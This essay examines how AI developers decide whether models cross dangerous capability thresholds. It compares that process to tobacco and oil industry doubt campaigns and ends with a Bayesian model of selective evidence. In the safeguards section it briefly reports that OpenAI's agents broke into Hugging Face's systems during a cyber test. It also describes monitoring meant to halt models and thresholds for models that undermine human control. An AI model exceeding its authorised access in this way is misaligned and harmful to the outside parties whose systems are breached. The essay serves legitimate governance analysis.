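# Strategic doubt about dangerous AI capability thresholds

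## Capability thresholds and the doubts they invite

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set out in advance, at which an AI developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Most thresholds concern help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on computer systems, or the automation of AI research. The company promises that if a model reaches that level, it will put specified protections in place before going further. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early policy of this kind in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised in the first version to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

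Other companies followed after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and twelve have now published frameworks. Lawmakers have begun to build on these documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

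A threshold determination is the formal decision that a model has or has not reached a capability threshold. A company usually makes it about its own product, largely on evidence it gathered itself, and a good deal of money can depend on the result. Some industries in a similar position, most famously tobacco, worked to keep the science looking unsettled. Judging whether this could happen with AI requires knowing how these determinations are made.

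### From a written threshold to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability: High, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI ran its model Astra on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a score) and had experts test it against a hardened browser and operating system. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. The safeguards included firmer refusals, monitoring that can halt the model's work, and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

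When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter protections, including measures to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution. The model's test results had improved to the point where the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training who tried to build such weapons. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July 2026, has a long section on risk reports, with rules for redactions and outside review.

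Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. One in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers AI research, and a model reaches it once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Besides testing the model, Google may look at how much its own research has sped up. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but some automation of its components with people still involved. For a model that reaches the level, Google recommends stronger security around the weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to run it.

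### The wording, and how it changes

The wording of a threshold can create doubt before anyone runs a test. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, which leaves unclear whether a browser and an operating system would be enough. A sceptic could say no, and someone more worried could answer, equally consistent with the wording, that a model able to break those two can presumably break weaker ones.

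To measure how much the frameworks specify, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a safety organisation, scored all twelve from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 51%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting practices already in use elsewhere.

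The results were worse on precision. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, and none stated one as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for instance, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. For comparison, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation standard, under which a failure that prevents safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

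Most of the thresholds also lack numbers. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on quantifying them. A common threshold is "meaningful uplift", where uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with ordinary tools such as web search. The frameworks rarely specify how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI did set a numerical threshold for AI that improves AI, which is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

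Stelling and colleagues also noted revisions at two companies. Google DeepMind had defined its AI research threshold with an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The next version kept "substantially accelerating" but dropped the example. It also merged two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one that had none. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, changed "would" to "may" in several places and removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Its final version, from August 2025, also left out specific capability thresholds that had appeared in a draft. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber ability.

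The timing of xAI's change looks bad, but it does not show why the company made it. Stelling and colleagues note that a revision may reflect a lesson learned, and that a company can become stricter in practice even as the wording of its policy becomes looser. Google DeepMind (2025) said its rewrite "sharpened" the definitions. That may be sincere, but a definition can describe the danger its writers have in mind more exactly and still give outsiders less to check. Anthropic's version 3.0, of February 2026, weakened the company's commitment by removing the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do, but Anthropic published its reasons at length, so critics can respond to them.

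These scores measure documents, not conduct, and they reward a company for having a threshold even if it is set in the wrong place. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy from May 2025. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. A low score is therefore poor evidence of recklessness. It is better evidence that an outsider with both the framework and a model's test results often could not tell whether the company had kept its word. Wording that loose creates uncertainty even if nobody intends it to.

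### From the test to the decision

A threshold defined in words still needs a test, which the company chooses. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's framework does not detail its capability tests. Astra's results show why the choice of test matters. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. But those flaws may have been in its training data, so the perfect score could partly reflect memory. OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor.

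Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing an ability out with better tools, prompts and computing time. A low score alone cannot establish whether the model lacks the ability or the testers stopped early. Google concedes that other people may try much harder to elicit dangerous abilities than it does in its assessments, and concludes that its tests should err on the side of caution. It sets "alert thresholds" that a model is meant to reach before the actual capability threshold. If a model reaches the alert threshold and Google judges it to be still far from danger, the response may include moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the threshold was badly placed, but a company that wanted fewer alerts would do the same. Five of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on showing that their elicitation matches what real attackers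 could manage.

A capability test doesn't establish how much harm a model would cause in the world, since building an attack in a laboratory is different from shutting down a hospital. Koessler and colleagues treat capability as a proxy for risk that is better than training compute and easier to measure than risk itself. They consider limits on risk more principled, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a limit on estimated risk may tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. Some judgement about harm is still needed later. When Google weighs whether its safeguards suffice, it may count the fact that a rival's equally capable model is already public with weaker protections, since its own release would then add little risk. Google also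 says that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Companies assign that judgement to different people. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, makes recommendations under the *Preparedness Framework*. Leadership then decides, and the board may reverse the decision. Under the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together. Google once named three internal councils and now refers to "the appropriate governance function". Several companies also use third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a model or review the developer's evidence. None of the twelve frameworks contains a promise to let these evaluators write their reports without interference.

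### Who has to prove what

Missing a threshold crossing leaves a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, while a false alarm puts costly safeguards on a model that does not need them. Which error is more likely depends heavily on the burden of proof. A rule-in standard applies safeguards only once evidence shows that the model has reached the threshold, while a rule-out standard applies them unless evidence shows that the model is below it.

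In a hypothetical example, a study estimates that a model raises novices' success at some dangerous task by 15 percentage points, with a plausible range from 2 to 28, and the threshold for extra safeguards is 20. The study has neither shown nor ruled out that the increase reaches 20 points, so the developer would release the model without the extra safeguards under the rule-in standard but with them under the rule-out standard.

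The choice between the standards depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability, on present evidence, that the model has crossed the threshold, *M* the harm from a missed crossing and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Safeguards are worth having when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). Two people who agree about every test result can therefore disagree about whether to apply safeguards. Someone who thinks a missed crossing is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should want them once *p* exceeds 1%, while someone who thinks the two are equally bad should wait until it exceeds 50%.

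Companies use both standards, sometimes for the same model. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. OpenAI tightened security and paused some internal work on that basis, more than three weeks before it made the positive finding. Google's framework also uses both standards. Its lower-tier level for models that might evade oversight applies when Google "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control, but its AI research threshold applies only once the acceleration has happened.

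Whether a developer in a hurry benefits from uncertainty depends on the standard of proof. If safeguards are required only after a model is shown to be dangerous, every unresolved question delays them, so the developer gains by finding fault with alarming studies. If they are required until danger is ruled out, unresolved questions keep them in place, and the developer gains by settling those questions early, on thin evidence of safety.

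### Strategic doubt and who gains from it

Strategic doubt is uncertainty that someone produces, selects or prolongs because it serves an interest, whether or not the individual claims are true. The last part of the definition matters most, because true claims can also be used this way. OpenAI said that ExploitBench may be contaminated, which was true and useful, and then built a better test. A company that preferred not to find that its model had crossed a capability threshold could have made the same true statement without building a better test, and left out other relevant facts.

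That also makes motive hard to prove. Honest scientists and stalling companies both ask for larger samples and better controls. People inside a company may sincerely believe the interpretation of the evidence that suits it, in which case there is no plan to uncover. Historians of tobacco could read the companies' internal papers, but someone judging an AI developer mostly has its publications and conduct, which can be described without presuming a motive. People disagree honestly when they can name evidence that would change their minds and would change them if it appeared, and people with money at stake can do this too.

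Interests can still be mapped. The entries in this table follow from each party's position and are not findings about what anyone has done.

| Party | Possible gain from a missed crossing | Possible gain from a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Earlier release, cheaper operation | A reputation for powerful models and for caution |
| Rival developers | A precedent for weaker safeguards of their own | A competitor slowed down |
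| Investors | Revenue sooner | A higher valuation for a seemingly stronger product |
| Safety groups | Easier relations with developers | Attention, donations, support for regulation |
| Third-party evaluators | Continued access and repeat work | Demand for more testing |
| Governments | A faster national industry | Grounds for new powers or privileged access |

Crossing a capability threshold burdens developers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great expense and delay from new security requirements, and puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. Not all of this came from the threshold, since a two-week pause in training also followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber test. Still, a company facing such burdens has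 an obvious reason to prefer the conclusion that its model has not yet crossed the threshold.

Companies may also be tempted to exaggerate a model's dangers, though this gets less attention. Calling a model too dangerous for general release implies that it is very capable, and the announcement reaches customers and investors as well as safety researchers. Restricted access can make a product more desirable. Rules written in response to an alarming claim may burden smaller competitors more than the company that made it. Exaggeration carries little risk under a rule-out standard, because "we cannot rule it out" commits the company to very little. If the model later proves harmless, the statement was still true when the company made it. A company can make the same statement because it remains worried after thorough testing or because it has done little testing.

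## How cigarette and oil companies kept settled questions open

The best-documented case of strategic doubt began in 1953, when American cigarette makers faced growing evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. They responded with a joint public relations campaign that lasted more than forty years. Oil companies later cast doubt on climate science in much the same way. A 2025 report on AI policy for the governor of California drew on both histories.

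### The mouse study and the "Frank Statement"

In 1952 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported a "real association" between smoking and lung cancer. A sceptic could reply that smokers might differ from other people in some other way that explained the cancers. In 1953 the American researcher Ernest Wynder and colleagues painted condensed cigarette smoke on the skin of mice. *Tobacco Explained* (Bates and Rowell, 2004), a collection of quotations from industry papers compiled for the anti-smoking group ASH, reports that cancerous tumours developed in 44% of the animals. The experiment did not settle whether smoking causes lung cancer in people, because mouse skin is not a human lung, but it showed that smoke contained something able to cause cancer, which the statistics alone could not show.

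In December 1953, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* traces the campaign back to this meeting. In the minutes, the firm wrote of getting the industry "out of this hole". In another memo from the same month, it said its essential job was to "stop public panic" and named a single problem, "confidence, and how to establish it", so the job did not include finding out whether cigarettes caused cancer.

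On January 4, 1954, the cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers, reaching about 43 million people. They told readers that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on which was responsible, and that there was no proof smoking was one of them. They also promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", as quoted by PBS, under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity". In a December draft, the companies had also pledged never to sell a product shown to cause serious disease and to keep the public informed of relevant facts, but Bates and Rowell show that this passage was cut before publication.

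Much of the advertisement was defensible when it appeared, since experts did disagree. Later the same month, Britain's health minister told a Cabinet committee that the statistics pointed to a causal link, though nobody knew precisely how smoking caused cancer or how much cancer it caused. The companies had roughly the same evidence, with the same gaps, but they reported the gaps without the conclusion.

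The executives' own beliefs are less clear. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer who represented the industry, recalled that many of its officials in 1953 thought the charges would turn out to be false. But that year Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm the link. In 1958 scientists from British American Tobacco (BAT) toured laboratories in the United States and Canada, including those of rival companies, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Any executives who sincerely doubted the link in 1954 must have found it hard to keep doubting it after that.

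### A research committee that avoided the question

The promised research body was the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to Tobacco Tactics, Hill and Knowlton ran it from one floor below the firm's offices in the Empire State Building. The geneticist Clarence Cook Little was its scientific head. The companies chose the advisory board, and none of the original members was known to favour the idea that cigarettes cause disease.

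In a 1960 court case, Little said the committee had done no work on tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that it was carcinogenic. He also refused to fund animal experiments because he said they were relevant only to animals, and the committee did not sponsor epidemiology, the study of disease patterns in human populations.

Each of these positions has some merit, since animals do respond differently from people and population studies can mislead. But nobody could ethically make people smoke for thirty years to see what happened. Someone who holds all of these positions has therefore ruled out every kind of evidence that could count, and fails the test for honest disagreement.

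The committee did pay for real science. Most of the scientists funded by its successor, the Council for Tobacco Research, believed that smoking caused serious disease. But in a 1989 survey of grant holders, only one in six said that their work had anything to do with smoking and health. Industry money also did not always produce results that favored the industry. According to testimony at a U.S. congressional hearing in the late 1970s, the American Medical Association had spent $15 million from tobacco companies on research that supported the case against smoking.

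### How the Surgeon General argued for causation

By 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, had asked an advisory committee to judge the evidence on smoking. The committee had no decisive experiment, so it worked from 29 retrospective studies, which compared the past smoking of lung cancer patients with that of people without the disease, and seven prospective studies, which followed smokers and non-smokers and counted how many in each group fell ill.

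The committee held that a statistical link cannot prove causation by itself and that the decision is a matter of judgement. It then set out five things to look for:

- Consistency: whether different researchers, using different methods and populations, find the same link.
- Strength: how much higher the risk is. Men who smoked had about nine to ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at least twenty times.
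- Specificity: how closely the suspected cause goes with this disease and not with others. This was the weakest point, since smoking went with several diseases.
- Timing: whether the exposure comes before the illness.
- Coherence: whether the link fits everything else known about the disease, such as its rise over the decades after cigarettes became popular.

Each further kind of evidence made rival explanations harder to defend. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a gene might make people both want to smoke and prone to cancer. Such a gene could explain the basic association, but it could not easily explain why lung cancer had risen so steeply within a few decades, since a population's genes do not change that fast, or why people who quit smoking had lower risks than those who continued. A defender of the gene hypothesis would need a separate explanation for each of these facts,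 whereas the hypothesis that smoking causes cancer explains them all. The committee concluded that smoking was causally related to lung cancer in men and that its effect far outweighed all other factors.

In July 1963, before the Surgeon General's report came out, Addison Yeaman, general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote an internal memo on the damage it might do. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats the memo as evidence that top executives knew of the dangers of smoking by then. Yeaman suggested a voluntary warning on packets, while joking about being tarred and feathered for it. Within weeks of the report's release, George Weissman of Philip Morris wrote in a memo that the industry needed to give smokers a "psychological crutch" so that they would continue smoking. SourceWatch's *Countering the 1964 U.S. Surgeon General's Report on Smoking* reproduces Weissman's memo.

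Earlier denials also gave cigarette companies a reason to keep denying that anything was wrong with their product, even if they wanted to fix it. According to minutes quoted in PBS's *Act II, Scene 1*, W. V. Reid of Brown & Williamson's Australian affiliate told a 1962 BAT conference that the industry had naturally begun by denying the problem "at the P.R. level". If it now developed a safer cigarette, he said, it would have to reverse itself in public, which he thought practically impossible.

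### "Doubt is our product"

The most famous sentence in the tobacco papers comes from a nine-page 1969 memo. Writers often attribute it only to "a tobacco executive" or to the industry as a whole, but the memo can be traced with reasonable certainty to Brown & Williamson. It belongs to that company's collection in the industry archive, according to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*. Who wrote it is uncertain, though SourceWatch's editors guess that it was a marketing supervisor named Robert Pittman, working with colleagues.

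The memo is a marketing proposal to put editorial text about smoking and health into cigarette advertisements. Its author wrote that "doubt is our product" since it was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The company then prepared such advertisements for its Kool brand and tested them on focus groups.

The memo proves an intention to create a controversy for commercial reasons, which is enough for strategic doubt, sincere or not. It is not quite a confession of lying, though people usually read the sentence that way. One aim listed in a neighbouring document was to free millions of people from the "false conviction" that smoking causes lung cancer, and the 1969 author hoped that a controversy would let the industry put across "the real facts". Whoever wrote this may have believed it, or may have been writing for colleagues who liked to hear it. To show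 that people in the industry knew better, historians rely on other papers, such as the reports by company chemists.

The clearest criticism of the strategy came from S. J. Green, BAT's head of research and a member of its board, in a 1976 essay on smoking and causation. *What the BAT chief scientist had to say about causality* (Glantz, 2026) reprints a long passage from it. Green explained that legal considerations dominated the companies' public position. They wanted to be able to dispute that a particular cigarette had injured a particular person, so they denied that smoking caused disease at all. Green wrote that the industry had "retreated behind impossible demands for 'scientific proof'", which had never been required for legal or political action.

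Green thought evidence about large groups was good enough to guide public policy and to conclude that smoking raised the rate of certain diseases in certain groups, but not to support an individual's claim for damages, since nobody could tell which smokers would have fallen ill anyway. This distinction suited BAT, which was worried about such claims, but it is still sound. The proof needed depends on the decision, as it does when weighing the two kinds of error in setting safeguards for AI models.

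Bates and Rowell also quote Green's harsher version, which they date to 1976 in one place and 1980 in another: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Green added that it was usually the first reaction of the guilty. This is a poor rule for detecting guilt, because innocent people demand proof too. Green's claim about delay holds up better, because if no attainable evidence would meet a demand, agreeing to it means doing nothing, whatever the motives of the person who makes it.

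### How intent came to light

For about forty years, outsiders could suspect cigarette companies of a strategy of doubt but had little evidence of one. Smokers sued in two waves, from 1954 to 1973 and from 1983 to 1992, and mostly lost because juries held them responsible for their own habit.

In 1994 someone who signed as "Mr. Butts" sent a box of Brown & Williamson papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. Merrell Williams, who worked for one of the company's law firms, had taken them. Glantz gave them to the university library. As Glantz recounts in Times Higher Education's *Stubbing out the truth*, the collection grew to about 10,000 pages, including some from Green's private papers and some that Brown & Williamson itself supplied to counter press stories. The Journal of the American Medical Association published a series of studies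 of the documents in July 1995. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), one of those studies, examined how the companies' lawyers helped choose which scientific projects to fund.

Lawsuits by American states then forced the companies to release far more. The UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million documents that anyone can search. Anti-smoking campaigners have picked most of the famous quotations, and in 1998 Imperial Tobacco complained that any single paper had to be read in the context of many others. That is a fair objection to a leak of a few thousand pages, but a much weaker one when readers can look up the context themselves.

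*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 2025 review, describes a 1989 planning document written for a large British tobacco company. The document showed that companies knew voluntary agreements on marketing and labelling did not work, and promoted them to forestall laws and gain access to governments. Public conduct could not have revealed this, because a company that signs a voluntary agreement for these reasons looks the same from outside as one that signs in good faith.

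The US government sued the main manufacturers in 1999 under racketeering law, which covers organised fraud. The trial lasted about nine months, and its evidence included over 10,000 documents, according to a government summary on the Tompkins County Health Department's website. On August 17, 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled for the government in a 1,683-page opinion. Because the case was civil, the government had to show only that its account was more likely true than not. Kessler concluded that the companies had deceived the public for 50 years and that "they suppressed research, they destroyed documents", according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*.

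The companies paid much less than the government had hoped. An appeals court had already barred Kessler from making them give up past profits. The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeals in June 2010, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. Kessler had also ordered the companies to publish corrections, which appeared in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018. Researchers obtained proof of intent some 40 years after the meeting at the Plaza Hotel. The judgment came 53 years after the meeting, and the first public correction nearly 64 years after it.

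### What Exxon forecast and what it told the public

The evidence about oil companies is largely quantitative. In 2015, journalists found that Exxon's scientists had been warning its executives about global warming since at least 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) evaluated how accurate those scientists' forecasts had been.

Supran and colleagues reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by the company's scientists. Twelve of these contained forecasts of future temperature and the rise in carbon dioxide behind them, 16 in all, made between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models for twelve of the 16 forecasts, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside research. Supran's team digitized the graphs and compared each forecast with the warming observed through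 2019.

A simple comparison of temperatures can be unfair, because a forecaster may understand the climate well and still guess wrongly how much fuel people will burn. So they made a second comparison, of how much warming each forecast implied for a given push on the climate:

implied warming per doubling of CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, measured in watts per square metre, and it is 3.7 when carbon dioxide doubles. A forecast counted as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero.

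By this test, between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on how they are counted. On temperature alone, 10 of the 16 forecasts passed (63%), but several were high and low versions of one scenario in the same graph. If each graph or table counts once, 10 of 12 passed (83%). With the adjustment for forcing, the result is 75% by either count.

Vague forecasts pass a test like this more easily, because wide error bars are more likely to include the actual outcome. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated skill scores, which compare a forecast's errors with those from predicting no change. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one no better than predicting no change scores zero. The company's forecasts averaged 67%, and those from its own models averaged 72%. Independent forecasts of the period averaged 69%, and those NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored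 between 38% and 66%. The earliest company forecast, from 1977, overestimated warming and did worse than predicting no change.

The company told the public something else, as these examples from Supran and colleagues show.

| Question | Company scientists | Company in public |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone forecast warming? | About 0.20°C per decade, give or take 21% (average of forecasts, 1977–2003) | Projections rest on "completely unproven climate models" or "sheer speculation" (1999) |
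| When will human-caused warming be detectable? | Around 2000, give or take five years (1979–1985) | Uncertainty still limits "objective, quantitative determinations" of the human role (2004) |
| Is an ice age coming? | No, carbon dioxide will make the Earth hotter than in 150,000 years (1977) | In the 1970s "people were concerned about global cooling" (2001) |
| How much worse is 600 parts per million of CO₂ than 450? | About 1.3°C more warming (1982) | Unknown, since the models "simply are not that good" (2015) |

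The company's scientists did not hide the real uncertainty about the climate. Their error bars were about as wide as those of academics, at 21% against 16%. But they never suggested that the uncertainty was large enough for human-caused warming to be zero or indistinguishable from natural changes. Executives were still making such suggestions in the early 2010s. The company expressed much more doubt in public than its own calculations showed, which describes its conduct fairly precisely without guessing at motives.

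There is also some evidence of motive. In a 1988 internal memo, an Exxon employee set out a plan to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. According to a commentary in Project Syndicate, Frank Luntz, a Republican consultant, told clients in 2002 that voters would change their views if they came to believe the science was settled.

The study's comparison with independent scientists of the time is more informative than its accuracy figures, because a forecast that came true may still not have justified certainty in 1982. Five of the twelve documents were peer-reviewed papers, so not all the forecasts were secret. The discrepancy was between the company's science, published and unpublished, and its public relations.

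Supran and Oreskes are also not neutral. Both have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell fossil fuel shares, and the Rockefeller Family Fund partly funded the work by Supran and colleagues. They disclose their roles in the article. They should face the same suspicion as the companies, but there is little reason for it here because the documents are public and anyone can redo the arithmetic.

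### Six tactics

Three standard works on such campaigns are *Merchants of Doubt* by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, *Golden Holocaust* by the historian Robert Proctor, and *Doubt Is Their Product* by the epidemiologist David Michaels. They cover different industries but overlap a good deal, and six tactics recur across them.

1. Calling for more research. In 1968 Janet Brown, a lawyer for the cigarette maker American Brands, defended the industry's policy to "research the disease" instead of tobacco. According to the internal letter that Bates and Rowell quote, Brown argued that studying cancer in general kept alive the claim that science did not yet know enough to concentrate on cigarettes.

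2. Moving the standard of proof. In 1954 the companies pointed out that the authorities did not agree. In October 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged on its website an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer. Four months later a letter on its behalf told the US financial regulator that this was not an admission that cigarettes cause illness. Agreement among scientists, once it arrived, was no longer enough.

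3. Reanalysing hostile data. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women married to heavy smokers had more lung cancer. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, publicised a statistician's claim that Hirayama had miscalculated. A Brown & Williamson lawyer noted in a memo that July that a scientist working for the German industry thought Hirayama was right and that the institute knew it. Companies in other industries now hire specialists in "product defense" to pick apart unwelcome studies, and opponents of clean air rules did much the same to research on air pollution.

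4. Selecting evidence. Hill and Knowlton put out a newsletter with items such as "Lung Cancer Found in Non-Smoking Nuns", as the notes to The Parrot and the Igloo record. The story may well have been true, since some non-smokers do get lung cancer. This is selective sharing, the promotion of only those genuine findings that favour one side, and philosophers have simulated how it can mislead people who reason well.

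5. Hiding funding. The marketing scholar J. J. Boddewyn put out reports in 1983 and 1986 on whether advertising bans reduce smoking, without disclosing ties to the industry. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* uses internal papers to trace the company's hand in them.

6. Demanding balance in the press. In 1955 Edward R. Murrow, then the best-known journalist on American television, covered smoking and lung cancer. Oreskes and Conway recount how the industry pressed for balanced treatment, and Little appeared on air for its side. Asked what would happen if researchers found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes, Little promised that it "would be made public immediately".

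Honest people also do everything on this list except hide their funding, so matching every item would not prove strategic doubt. The cases above are damning because of further evidence, usually a private document that contradicts the public position. The Hirayama affair would look like an ordinary technical dispute without the lawyer's memo.

Researchers also dispute who came up with these methods. Michaels and others have often credited the tobacco industry, but *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, a 2025 history, argues that sugar companies invented many of them first. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* documents a link between the two industries. In 1954 the tobacco committee hired Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of the research foundation that the sugar industry set up in 1943.

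### How much delay the campaigns caused

The companies meant to delay action, but their intent does not show how far they succeeded. Oreskes argued on a podcast for the Center for Humane Technology that such campaigns did delay regulation. Opinion surveys provide some support for this. In January 1954, 41% of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and the figure did not reach 92% until 1999. In a 1970 survey sponsored by R. J. Reynolds, 68% of smokers either agreed that smoking in moderation was safe or did not know. But smokers had their own reasons to believe this, because nicotine is addictive and people tend to think they will quit in time. The surveys cannot separate the effect of the campaign from that of wishful thinking.

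In its exhibition *Blowing Smoke*, the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society also blames government, universities, foundations and health organisations for pursuing money for "endless research, not action" after 1964. This explanation partly competes with one that blames the companies alone, but it also helps explain how their campaign worked, since the centre traces the habit to the industry's own research committee. If other institutions had not wanted the grants, calls for more research would have gained the companies less time.

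Britain's experience suggests that doubt may not have been the main obstacle to government action. Its health minister accepted in January 1954 that the evidence pointed to a causal link, but the government did little for years. Tobacco taxes and the popularity of smoking may explain the delay better than confusion about the science. The industry's campaign was strongest in the United States, but even there it did not stop every response. Congress required warnings on cigarette packets in 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's report.

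Estimates of the campaign's effect now also matter in court. Companies facing lawsuits from smokers have begun to argue that "everyone knew but no one had proof", as Proctor put it in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). That would mean the campaign fooled nobody and smokers have only themselves to blame. Both sides therefore have a financial interest in the estimate, the companies in a low one and the smokers who sue in a high one. Proctor has testified for smokers as an expert witness.

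Perhaps the best evidence is a 1972 memo that nobody then expected to become public. In it, Fred Panzer, a vice-president of the Tobacco Institute, reviewed nearly twenty years of the industry's strategy for the institute's president. The strategy included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Panzer thought this had worked in the courts and in politics but was failing with public opinion. He wrote that it was never meant to win the argument and had always been "a holding strategy". Panzer was pitching a new plan and so had some reason to criticize the old one, which makes his praise for its results in court and in politics more believable. Nobody has been able to measure how long the industry would have held out without the strategy.

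## A mathematical model of selective evidence

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates a scientific community with and without a propagandist, a comparison nobody can make for the cigarette companies' real campaign in the 1950s. The paper tests whether selected evidence can mislead people who reason correctly from everything that reaches them. Selected evidence often misled them in the simulations, even though every study was honest and the propagandist never lied.

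### Scientists, policy makers and a propagandist

The people in the model choose between two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. Everyone knows that the old option, A, succeeds half the time. The new option, B, is slightly better and succeeds, say, 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that B is either better or worse than A by that margin.

Each scientist starts with a random credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that B is the better option. The simulation then goes in rounds:

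1. Scientists with a credence above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times. The others use A and learn nothing new from it.
2. Scientists look at their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. They revise their credences by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence.
3. Policy makers, who do no research, revise their credences in the same way, using the results of the scientists they listen to. They begin as sceptics, with credences between 0 and 0.5.
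4. The propagandist looks at all the results, picks out those in which B did worse than A's 50%, and passes them on to every policy maker.

A run ends when every scientist has given up on B or every scientist is about 99% sure of it. Weatherall and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and left out the runs in which the scientists themselves settled on the wrong answer, at most 10% of the total. They used both a ring, in which each scientist hears from two neighbours, and a complete network, in which everyone hears from everyone.

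### A worked example

Chance alone produces many studies that the propagandist can use. If B succeeds 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-trial studies will show it succeeding in fewer than half the trials. The same is true of about 13% of hundred-trial studies and under 0.1% of thousand-trial studies.

To see what such results do to a policy maker, take a study with *n* trials and *x* successes. Each success is 0.55/0.45 times as likely if B is better than if B is worse, and each failure is less likely by the same factor. The failures therefore cancel an equal number of successes, and Bayes' rule becomes

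new odds = old odds × (0.55/0.45)^(2*x* − *n*)

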